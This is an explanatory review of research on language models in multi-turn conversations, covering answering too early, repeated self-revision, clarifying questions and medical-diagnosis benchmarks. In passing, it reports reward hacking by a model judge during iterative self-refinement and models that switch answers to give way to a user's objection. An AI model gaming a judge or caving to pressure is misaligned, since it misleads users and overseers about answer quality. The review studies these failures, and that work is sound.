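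For Qwen2.5-7B, training with the anchor method raised accuracy on maths problems given in pieces from 63.8% to 85.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, raised it to 80.3%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the anchor. Training the model to imitate correct answers raised it to 74.0%, and training it on pairs of good and bad replies didn't help (63.3%). When the user corrected wrong values, ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly better than the anchor method (83.6% versus 82.2%).

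The anchor may be most useful when there is no list of right answers, as is common with advice. A version that used only the bonus did about as well as the full method, although the researchers still used right answers to choose its training conversations. Without that selection, the bonus-only version did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data.

The method closed the whole gap in maths for Qwen2.5-7B, but much less of it on tasks not included in the training. Across maths, Python, database queries and commands to tools, training raised the model's average multi-turn score from 55% to 74% of its single-turn score, closing a little under half of the gap. In Python, the figure rose only from 53% to 60%. Another method, RLAAR, which rewards a model for holding back until it has enough information, averaged 76%, helped by some training on code.

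Single-turn maths scores hardly changed, averaging 82.6% before training and 83.1% after. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B answered a simulated user who chose which fact to reveal next. Its multi-turn maths score rose from 44.3% to 65.4%, and its single-turn score fell from 78.2% to 75.4%. CollabLLM, a method that trains models to ask for more information, produced no improvement in that test.

### Teaching a model to wait and then answer

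Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five models to wait to answer until they have all the facts. In the first stage, each model imitates example conversations. The example replies say that information is missing and later ask for the specific fact the model still needs. The final reply is usually one the model itself wrote when given all the facts in one message.

The second stage runs two copies of the model on the same problem. The teacher is the original model, not a stronger one, and it answers a single message containing all the pieces. The student is the copy in training, which receives one piece per turn and writes its own reply each time. Once the student has all the pieces, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token at every position in the teacher's answer, and adjusts the student to reduce the difference.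 Only this final turn counts toward training.

The table gives accuracy on 103 maths problems. "One message" is Laban's CONCAT setting and "pieces" is SHARDED.

| Model | One message, before training | Pieces, before | Pieces, after | One message, after | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 52.6 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 100% |
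| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 82% |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 75% |

The smallest model's improvement came with a loss of 7.6 points on single messages. OLMo-2-13B lost 4.4 points, though this could be due to chance because there were so few problems. Llama-3.1-8B recovered fully with no visible loss on single messages.

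Learning to wait explains less than half of that recovery. The first stage alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second stage raised it to 71.7%. When the second stage used prewritten replies in the middle of the conversation instead of the student's own, accuracy reached only 60.0%, so the model apparently has to practise answering after the kind of text it produces. It also has to learn when to stop waiting. The share of conversations in which it had not attempted an answer after receiving every fact fell from 22% before training to 3% after.

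Simply telling a model to wait is much less dependable. Chen, Wu and Leskovec told five models not to assume any values and to answer only once the user had given all of them. This instruction helped the two largest models by about 7 points and hurt the other three, lowering Llama-3.1-8B to 31.3%. Using GPT-4o-mini to decide when the model had enough information to answer made all five worse.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

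In the *Found in Conversation* tests, conversations averaged about 5.3 turns both before and after training. Llama-3.1-8B went from a large loss of accuracy to none without any reduction in turns, so the loss can be avoided in multi-turn conversation. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because training could help a model compensate for a problem without removing its source. The deletion experiment and the traced errors both suggest that the model's own replies contribute to the loss, but deleting them restored only part of the accuracy. Spreading the facts over several messages may explain some of the remaining loss.

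Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, blame the format of the conversation, which doesn't show the model which messages matter. They score each user message for relevance, label it "confirmed" or "uncertain", and show the model the labelled history before its final answer. Without any training, this raised average scores for all three models on all three tasks they tried, by up to 37.7%. The labels themselves probably don't explain the improvement, because in the researchers' own example, a problem about a dance class, the method labels the question itself and one of the necessary facts "uncertain".

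The training results come from small models of at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mostly from school maths. Three of the five models in *Found in Conversation* still had about a fifth to a quarter of their original gap after training. The simulated users were also cooperative, and none insisted on a wrong value or changed the goal. In a small test on 20 problems, the user gave false values and later corrected them. The trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% on the same problems without the false values.

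Waiting is also easier to teach in maths, where a problem has a fixed set of facts and the model can detect when it has them all. The case of the woman with the sore calf has no fixed set, and a model that waited for a complete history could delay telling her to see a doctor. A model that gave provisional advice and dropped it when she mentioned the flight would serve her better. The anchor method is closer to this, because it trains a model to answer well even after a bad early reply, but its developers have not tested it on medical advice.

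## Asking the model to revise its answer again and again

Learning to wait does not help a model when the first message already contains every fact and the user only wants a better answer. How often users ask for a revision depends on what counts as one. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 10% of 159,134 WildChat queries ask the model to refine a reply. That is well above the 2.9% in ThoughtTrace, probably because the RefineBench figure includes messages that name the change the user wants.

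### Twelve turns of improvement

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, measured how a model's answers change when it is repeatedly asked to revise them. They gave four models 50 tasks in each of three domains and asked for eleven revisions of every first answer, for a total of twelve turns. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Some runs used only vague requests ("improve it", "make it better" or "refine it"), while others used requests that named a direction for the revision.

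| Domain | Task | Specific requests | Scoring at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Propose a research idea from a keyword | More novel; more practical | Gemini 2.5 Pro rated originality, feasibility and clarity |
| Code | Solve a data-analysis problem in Python | Faster; more readable | Automatic tests, plus Gemini's ratings of readability and of whether the code was overbuilt |
| Maths | Solve a hard competition problem | More detail on each step; a different method | Gemini compared the answer with the known one and rated the reasoning |

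The researchers also tracked the length of each answer, its share of new phrases, and how far its meaning had moved from the first answer. For the last of these, an embedding model turns each answer into a vector $V_t$, and the distance at turn $t$ is

$$D(t) = 1 - \frac{V_1 \cdot V_t}{\lVert V_1 \rVert \, \lVert V_t \rVert}$$

A distance of 0 means that the two answers have practically the same meaning.

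From turn two onwards, the model received only its own last answer and the request to improve it, which affects every result. It no longer had the original task, which a chatbot would normally still have in its context.

When models were repeatedly asked to revise ideas, the ideas improved in the quality requested but got worse in others. Claude, asked for more novelty on the keyword "ocean currents", first proposed swarms of small sensors that follow and map currents. Gemini rated this idea 6 out of 10 for originality and 5 for feasibility. Claude changed the sensors to engineered microbes at turn two (8 and 2) and to quantum-entangled organisms at turn three (9 and 1). The scores then stayed at 9 and 1 while the proposal turned into a series of jokes and metaphors about the ocean. When asked for more practical ideas, Claude scored close to full marks for feasibility and clarity by turn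 eight. Llama mostly repeated itself. Its last answers to the novelty request were over 16 times as long as its first, but only about 8% of their phrases were new.

Code was usually best on the first turn. Claude passed the tests on up to 90% of its first attempts, but its pass rate and GPT-OSS-20B's often fell close to zero by turn four. Some of Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. The missing task description probably explains much of this drop, since a model that can't see what the program is for can easily remove something the tests need. In one run the paper shows in full, the program passed for four turns and then failed because a required function had disappeared.

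In maths, by contrast, accuracy across all the requests rose from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama, with most new solutions appearing after turn seven. Asking for more detail on each step helped most, taking Llama to 82% and Claude to 76%, while vague requests left Llama between about 16% and 44%. These figures are somewhat suspect, because it would be remarkable for a small model to overtake Claude on olympiad-level problems just by elaborating on solutions that were nearly all wrong. Gemini graded all twelve attempts together with the correct answer in view, and it may have scored long ones too highly.

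Answers also got worse within individual runs. In one problem, any two numbers from 1 to $n$ are linked if they add up to a square, and the task is to find how large $n$ must be for all the numbers to be connected. At 13, the numbers 2, 7 and 9 link only to each other. Adding 14 joins them to the rest, because 2 + 14 = 16 and 11 + 14 = 25, so the answer is 14. The model first said 15, corrected this to 14 at turn three, and kept it for four turns. At turn seven it went back to 15 and kept that answer. A user who stopped at turn five would have had the right answer, but nothing in the conversation indicated that they should stop there.

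### The arithmetic of revision

A revision can fix a wrong answer or break a right one. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right beforehand, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

so revision helps only if $(1-a)f > ab$.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, with $f$ = 20% and $b$ = 10%. Revision fixes 6 of the 30 wrong answers and breaks 7 of the 70 right ones, and the score falls to 69. A model with the same two rates that starts with 50 right gains 10 and loses 5, which takes it to 55. The break-even point is $f/(f+b)$, or about 67% here. Repeated revision pulls both models towards that same figure:

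| Right at the start | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 | After many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 69 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 66.7 |
| 50 | 55 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 66.7 |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit and found that the predicted curves closely matched five rounds of actual revision on eight models, the strongest being GPT-4 Turbo. The theory assumes that $f$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the model sees only its latest answer, so results may differ in a long chat where every draft is still visible.

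Real rates vary a great deal. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models answer questions and then reconsider with no new information. On yes-or-no reading questions, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases. On school maths it did so in 10 of 28. Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers to the reading questions and broke only 5.4% of its right ones, and it still ended up slightly worse, because it had started with 89% right and its break-even point was about 87%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B also fixed 35% of its errors, in maths, and broke 19% of its right answers. It gained 25.5 points because it had started at 17%. (That starting score is oddly low for a model that got more than 70% of similar problems right in *Found in Conversation*, so some of the "fixes" may be repairs to badly formatted or unfinished answers.)

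The wording of the request also affects the rates. Zhang tried five instructions on 11 models, starting from the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, a neutral request least. Wording that pushed the model harder to switch made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

### Revising with nothing new to go on

Researchers have disagreed about self-correction since 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model criticise and rewrite its own answer for up to four rounds. The share of GPT-4's dialogue replies that judges preferred rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its maths score barely moved, from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some earlier gains came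 from using the answer key to decide when to stop, which sets $b$ to zero in the formula. GPT-4's score on school maths rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key, but without it fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

Huang, Chen and colleagues attributed another gain from revision to a revision request that described the task more fully than the original request had. The model had to write a sentence using a long list of given words. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first message, a single reply scored 81.8, compared with 61.1 for the original method after all its revisions. Revising the better first reply lowered the score to 75.1.

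Reasoning models already check their work before replying, which might make them better at revision or leave fewer errors to find. RefineBench tested 34 models, many of them reasoning models, on 1,000 problems that included law and humanities essays. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer met them all. In one version of the test, the models revised without guidance and could decide when to stop. In the other, the user told them which requirements they had missed.

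| Model | First answer | Turn five, no guidance | Turn five, told what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

Unguided revision works on some problems. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task, including logic puzzles in which the model sets variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on them without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, which offer no such check, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about one percentage point. It corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its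 right answers to wrong ones, and its score rose only because about a third of its initial answers were right.

A wrong draft can also pull the next attempt towards the same mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed models a wrong solution, told them to check it, and asked for a new one. On 13 competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% with no draft to 18.8% with one. The strongest models lost much less, with GPT-5 falling from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%. Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect, which fits the finding that some models improved when researchers deleted their earlier replies. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy declined when it revised its own answers repeatedly, but rose when it answered afresh each time and the most common answer was used.

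A more elaborate kind of self-review has done far better. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model write a proof, then gave the same model separate instructions to grade it strictly and list every error without fixing any. The model then used the list to revise the proof, and the cycle repeated. The system accepted a proof only if it passed five checks in a row, and rejected it if serious errors kept turning up. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models scored 21–38% when they picked the best of 32 attempts. The system used no outside tools, so a model can sometimes supply useful criticism itself. But a strict reader can check a proof one step at a time, and few chatbot users who type "improve it" would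 set off anything like this procedure.

### Revising with a test, a source or a specific criticism

The large gains in RefineBench's guided version came from giving the models information they didn't have. Lee and colleagues separated finding a fault from fixing it by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without saying which items it had missed. Its score rose from 29.5% to 75.8% over five turns, most of the way to the fully guided result. When the user named only half of the requirements, models handled those well but did poorly on the rest. The guided scores are a best case because the feedback came from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 used for marking. A real user who could write that checklist could also put it in the first message, although Lee and colleagues did not test this.

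Javaji's specific requests were much weaker than this kind of criticism. "Make it more practical" states what the user wants, but not what is wrong with the answer.

A source or a tool can provide the criticism when the user can't. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave models a program that tests whether a cited web link works, and let them replace bad links before finishing. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program checks only that a page exists, not whether it supports the claim, which usually matters more to somebody making a decision.

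Models also have to act on the criticism. For up to 14 rounds, the small model GPT-5 nano kept suggesting links that the program had already flagged. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of using software tools under detailed rules, models received an explanation of each rule they had broken. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of these errors and o3 only 19%.

### When the user cannot check the revision

A person who asks whether to see a doctor or take a job often has no quick way to compare two versions of the advice, whereas code can be checked against tests and a logic puzzle's answer against its conditions. Stav and colleagues found that revision helped least on tasks that involved little reasoning and gave the model little to check. One of these was recommending films, probably the closest of their tasks to everyday advice. In RefineBench, however, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law without guidance,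 perhaps because legal essays have a familiar set of issues to cover, which the model can use as a checklist.

Polish is not a reliable sign that a revised answer is better. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), repeated revision made answers wordier, and in one example the ninth answer beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Asking a model to pick the best version is also risky. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) reports that a model judge's scores can diverge from human ratings as the revisions continue.

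If the answer changes, the change is itself informative. Take the model with 70 of 100 right and suppose every question has two possible answers, such as "see a doctor today" and "wait". After one neutral request to reconsider, 87 answers stay the same, and 63 of those (72%) are right. Thirteen change, and the new answer is right in only 6 of them. The user should therefore treat a switch as a sign that the model is unreliable on this question, and look for outside evidence before accepting either version. (A switch that follows an objection from the user is harder to interpret, because the model may simply be giving way.)

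Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Zhang's version of the formula adds a weight $\lambda$ for the harm of breaking a right answer relative to the benefit of fixing a wrong one, so revision is worthwhile only if $(1-a)f > \lambda ab$. In the example that rises from 50 to 55, the benefit disappears once a broken answer matters twice as much as a fixed one. For the woman with the sore calf, the difference could be far more than twofold if revision removed correct advice to have a possible clot examined. If she has described everything in one message and the reply overlooks her flight, she would do better to point that out than to ask for a better answer.

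## Diagnosis when the model must question the patient

A patient can point out an overlooked flight only if they know that flights matter. Otherwise, the model has to ask about travel, which takes at least one more turn. A conversation can therefore draw on facts that a single reply can't, if the model asks the right questions and uses the answers.

### What one question is worth

A woman writes that it burns when she passes urine and asks what to do. According to *Optimizing the diagnostic work-up of acute uncomplicated urinary tract infections*, only about half of women with such symptoms have a urinary infection. Chlamydia is an important other possible cause and needs different treatment. Vaginal discharge or irritation makes a urinary infection less likely.

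Suppose 100 women send this message, and 50 of them have a urinary infection. The model can recommend treatment for one or a test for other causes. Either way, it is right for 50 women, and explaining the recommendation at greater length doesn't change that. Now suppose it first asks about discharge or irritation (the numbers are invented):

| Her answer | Urinary infection | Something else | Better advice | Women advised correctly |
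|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 40 | 15 | Treat the infection | 40 |
| Yes | 10 | 35 | Test for other causes | 35 |

The model is now right for 75 women. In general, if $x$ is a possible answer to the question and $a$ is a possible recommendation, the question is worth

$$V = \sum_x P(x)\,\max_a P(a \text{ is right} \mid x) - \max_a P(a \text{ is right})$$

Here that is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. A question has no value on this measure if no answer would change the advice. A longer reply could provide the same benefit by telling the woman what to do in each case and letting her choose. That works for one question, but three yes-or-no questions can produce eight cases.

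*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that some questions are useful mainly because they lead to better ones. For example, the model can ask the woman with the sore calf whether she has travelled recently and, if she has flown, how long she sat on the plane.

Questions also take up the user's time. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that asks only when the expected improvement is worth that time. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, about 6 points more than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, asking first often had no advantage. Medical advice is different because a patient may not realise that the answer is wrong.

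Models don't reliably make this trade-off by themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings, apparently because it put the extra effort into its answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models told only to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact.

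### KlinikeBench: an intake summary or a consultation

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated consultations. Clinicians from Canada and China wrote the cases, including the questions and actions they considered essential, and GPT-5.4-mini played the patient. Each model had 32 steps and at most ten exchanges with the patient. It could also use tools to look up records, order tests or make referrals, and it finished by recording a diagnosis.

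The researchers also gave some models a single message with an intake summary, which covered the main complaint, its severity and duration, the patient's background and history, medications, allergies and family history. They report the difference for five models:

| Model | Correct from the summary | Correct by dialogue | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 80.2% | +12.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.2% | 73.9% | +8.7 |
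| GPT-4o-mini | 49.0% | 51.4% | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 63.9% | 29.4% | −34.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 64.2% | 18.0% | −46.2 |

In dialogue, the model can order tests and ask about details that the summary omits. GPT-5.4's gain is therefore good evidence that it could gather useful information, but it doesn't show that a conversation is better than a complete message. It is also unclear how much the tests contributed, because the system stores only 130 case-specific study results across the 333 cases, and many other test orders produce only an acknowledgement.

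The DeepSeek models did much worse despite having more information available. DeepSeek-v4-pro may have struggled to operate the tools or finish the consultation properly, as it completed the required tool use in only 13.8% of cases. Failure to ask questions is an unlikely explanation, since it covered 87.8% of the essential topics, almost as many as Claude Opus 5.

Claude Opus 5 gave the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but passed the full assessment in only 29.4%. To pass, a model also had to ask about every essential topic, use all the required tools and meet any conditions on their use. Claude covered 89.9% of the essential topics on average, but used all the required tools in only 44.1% of cases.

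This standard is strict. The median case has four essential topics and five required tools, and a model fails if it omits any of them, even if the patient volunteers the missing fact. The tool check also covers only whether the model used a tool, not whether the result was useful. Fang and colleagues give no score for doctors on these cases, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures reflect poor care. Still, a model that reaches the correct diagnosis without an important test may have guessed.

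Allowing more steps did not steadily raise success rates. On 50 cases, Claude Opus 5 passed 34% with the default limit, 36% with 45 steps, 40% with 60 and 38% with no limit. Under the same conditions, Grok-4.7 passed 22%, 50%, 38% and 30%. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but Grok's gains over the default at 45 and 60 steps probably were not. Grok passed more cases mainly because it completed more of the required tool use, while its diagnostic accuracy hardly changed. The models were always limited to ten exchanges with the patient, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of a longer interview.

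Results also depend on which model plays the patient. In another set of 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 passed as few as 8% with one simulated patient and as many as 24% with another. Real people are even less predictable and may withhold information from a chatbot.

### The same evidence in one message or through questions

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, comes closer to a fair comparison. It turns 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. In the multi-turn version, the model starts with a one-sentence referral and has 50 turns to question the patient and request results. In the single-turn version, the model receives everything the patient could report and every available result in one message.

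All seven models were less accurate in dialogue, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points, when partly correct diagnoses are counted as correct. GPT-6 Luna had the largest drop, from 83.9% to 47.4%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the smallest, so the steep drop of the two DeepSeek models on KlinikeBench probably doesn't reflect a general weakness of DeepSeek models in conversation.

The researchers then gave every model the transcripts from the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, with its final diagnoses removed. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, and GPT-6 Luna's from 47.4% to 56.3%, slightly above GLM's 54.4%. Much of the weaker models' difficulty therefore came from the questions they asked rather than from how they interpreted the answers.

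Even with these transcripts, the models scored 9.9 to 27.6 points lower than with the complete record. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the gap to evidence that GLM never obtained. Some of the gap could also arise because the facts were scattered over a long conversation, as in the sharded tests. The complete record is an unrealistic standard for a patient's first message, because it includes scans and laboratory results that may point straight to the diagnosis.

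### Stopping early and missing the decisive question

More questions do not guarantee a better diagnosis. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all 50 turns in Hx2Dx, but Gemma was right in only 25.7% of cases. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 mostly older models on 1,387 cases from medical exams and journals, and found that accuracy usually stopped improving after 6–12 turns. Accuracy was also 13–39 points lower when the models had to question a simulated patient than when they read a structured record.

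The researchers also had three resident physicians and five of the models question the same simulated patient in 60 hard cases. The physicians were right 48% of the time and the models 27%. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that models tend to stop too early. In the main test, the models ended 45–100% of their consultations before the 20-turn limit.

However, the physicians stopped even earlier than the models, after an average of 7.3 turns compared with 12.3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model least likely to stop before the limit, was right in only 24.7% of cases in the main test, while GPT-4o stopped early in 91% of cases and was right in 31.6%. Stopping early seems to do harm mainly when the model has not yet asked the decisive question.

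In one case of heart failure, a patient with little medical knowledge talks about eating too much salt. Physicians tended to ask useful, targeted questions, such as whether he gets breathless when lying flat or wakes at night short of breath. Models asked generic questions and could end up suggesting a digestive problem.

A review of 943 consultations that three of the models failed found that they missed decisive questions in 30%. In 40%, they hedged or suggested further investigation even though they had enough evidence for a diagnosis. That counts as an error in this test, but hedging can be reasonable in practice. The woman with the sore calf needs to know she should be examined, even if the model can't tell her whether she has a clot.

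The comparison with physicians involved only three residents, and the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. The gap may be much smaller for current models.

### When to start testing a diagnosis

A good strategy can also do harm if the model starts using it too soon. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, gave GPT-4o up to 20 turns to question a simulated patient in each of 4,421 cases. After every turn, one part of the system listed the three most likely diagnoses. The researchers then showed this list to the part that questions the patient and told it to ask whatever would best distinguish between them.

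| When the model starts using the list to choose questions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never | 51.7% |
| Turn 2 | 34.7% |
| Turn 5 | 50.4% |
| Turn 10 | 52.8% |

Starting at turn ten improved performance by only about one point, while starting at turn two lowered it by 17. Sanghvi and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, where a weak early guess shapes everything that follows. At turn two the system has very little information, so it may spend the rest of the consultation distinguishing among three wrong diagnoses. The premature answers in the sharded tests cause a similar problem.

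The harm may be smaller with real patients, who could answer some of the questions that the simulated patient could not. The simulated patient answers "I don't know" whenever the case description lacks a detail. It did so in 69% of turns when the strategy started at turn two, compared with 59% without the strategy.

The same study helps separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of scattering facts across a conversation. Replacing the raw conversation with a written summary before each diagnosis raised accuracy from 52.8% to 54.9%. With the full case in one message, GPT-4o scored 66.8%, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from information the model never obtained. Sanghvi and colleagues' complete system, which combined the summary with three other additions, reached 57.4%.

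### Can a better first message replace the questions?

If missing information is the main problem, users might do just as well by putting more into the first message. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three types of prompt on summarising, explaining, planning and coding tasks. The raw prompt was short and vague. The checklist prompt added a role or rules, some context and the desired answer format. With the third, the model asked up to three clarifying questions before it answered. Ghosh and two others ran 24 trials of each prompt type with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

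| Prompt | Average score out of 8 | Average turns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |
| Clarifying questions | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |

The checklist did best overall, in a single turn and with the least text. But it gave the model more information as well as more structure. "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a seven-day trip for two adults on about $2,500, with art, walkable cities, vegetarian food and no driving. "Generate code for user input" became a request for a program that checks for palindromes. A user answering three questions may not have the chance to mention all of this, so the comparison doesn't show that a single message works better when the model gets the same facts either way.

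The result depends heavily on Grok, which scored 7.38 with the checklist and 5.50 with clarifying questions. For ChatGPT and Claude together, the gap was only about 0.3 points, and Claude did slightly better with questions. One person ran each model's trials and scored its answers, with no independent blind raters. The raw prompt's count of one turn is also misleading, because nobody followed up on its weak answers as a real user probably would.

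Ghosh's checklist should work well for people who know what they want and only need a reminder to write it down. It would be less useful to the woman with the sore calf, because filling in a role, context and format would not prompt her to mention a flight. She could instead ask the model to list all the information it needs before giving advice. *First Ask Then Answer* (2025) proposes a method of this kind, in which the model asks all its questions in one checklist and answers after the user has replied. This takes two turns and lets the model ask about travel before it suggests a strained muscle, though a third turn will still be needed if her answers raise a new question.

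## Diagnosis when alternatives are suggested one at a time

Even after telling a model everything, a patient often goes on to suggest diagnoses. A question like "Could it be an infection?" adds a possible answer but no new symptom or test result. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade Diagnostic Reasoning*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models diagnose worse when the possible answers come up one at a time than when they appear together. Most did, and the researchers call this loss the conversation tax.

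The researchers tested 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The questions came from MedQA (the US medical licensing exam), MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and the Clinical Challenges from JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. The JAMA questions describe difficult real cases and ask what the doctor should do next. The open models answered 1,200 questions from each set and the two OpenAI models answered 400.

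### One question in two forms

Suppose a question describes the woman with the sore calf in full, including the swelling and the flight, and asks for the most likely cause. The correct answer is a blood clot, and the wrong options are a muscle strain, a skin infection and a burst cyst behind the knee. In the single-message form, the model sees all four and picks one. In the multi-turn form, it starts with two options and then has to stick with its choice or switch to a new one. This constructed example shows the three tests:

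| | Keeping a correct answer | Keeping a correct "none of the above" | Switching to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Clot or strain? | None of the above, or strain? | None of the above, or strain? |
| Turn 2 | Stick with clot, or switch to infection? | Stick with "none", or switch to infection? | Stick with "none", or switch to clot? |
| Turn 3 | Stick with clot, or switch to cyst? | Stick with "none", or switch to cyst? | (ends after turn 2) |

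Guo and colleagues call the first behaviour positive conviction, the second negative conviction and the third flexibility. In both conviction tests, the conversation ends as soon as the model picks a wrong option. MedQA questions have four wrong options, so they take up to four turns.

The measure of conviction is a survival rate. For $n$ questions, let $y_i$ be the correct choice on question $i$ and $\hat{y}_{i,t}$ the model's choice at turn $t$. The share of questions on which the model is still right after $T$ turns is

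$$C_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_{i,t} = y_i)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the choice is correct and 0 when it is wrong, so one wrong choice makes the product 0. If a model has a 90% chance of staying right at each of three turns, out of 100 questions it is still right on 90 after the first turn, 81 after the second, and about 73 after the third.

### Is the loss only arithmetic?

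Choosing among four options is harder than choosing between two, so a fall from 90% to 73% doesn't show that conversation does harm. In a companion paper using the same question sets, *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models averaged 76.6% on MedQA with two options and 57.4% with all five. Measuring the effect of conversation therefore requires comparing the survival rate with the score on the full list.

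A model with one stable ranking of the options would score the same whether it saw them all at once or one at a time. If it ranks the clot first, it picks the clot from the full list and also prefers it to each alternative. If it ranks the infection above the clot, it gets the full list wrong and switches to the infection when that is suggested. Any gap between the two scores means that the model's preferences changed with the presentation.

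Accuracy was lower over several turns than in a single turn for 14 of the 17 models on MedQA, 14 on the JAMA cases and 16 on MedMCQA. The average loss on MedQA was 16.4 points, but more than half of it came from Qwen 3 8B, 14B and 32B, which scored close to the 6% that a model would get by tossing a coin at each of four turns. Without them, the average loss is about 7.6 points. The smaller Qwen 3 4B did better over several turns on some questions, so the cause may be how those three models handled the format.

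Some of the remaining loss could come from random variation in the models' choices. Suppose a model picks the right answer from four options 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If the same preferences govern a choice between two options, it picks the right one in 70 of every 80 cases, or 87.5%. Over three turns that gives 0.875³, or 67%, which is 3 points below its single-message score, even though no suggestion has influenced it. The same calculation for three models on the JAMA cases gives:

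| Model | All options together | Expected one at a time, from random variation alone | Actual result one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 66.0% | about 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 63.6% | about 38% |

The middle column is a rough estimate because it assumes that every question is equally hard and every wrong option equally tempting. Still, this kind of randomness is enough to explain GPT-5.2's loss of 2.3 points, while the other two models lost far more than it would produce.

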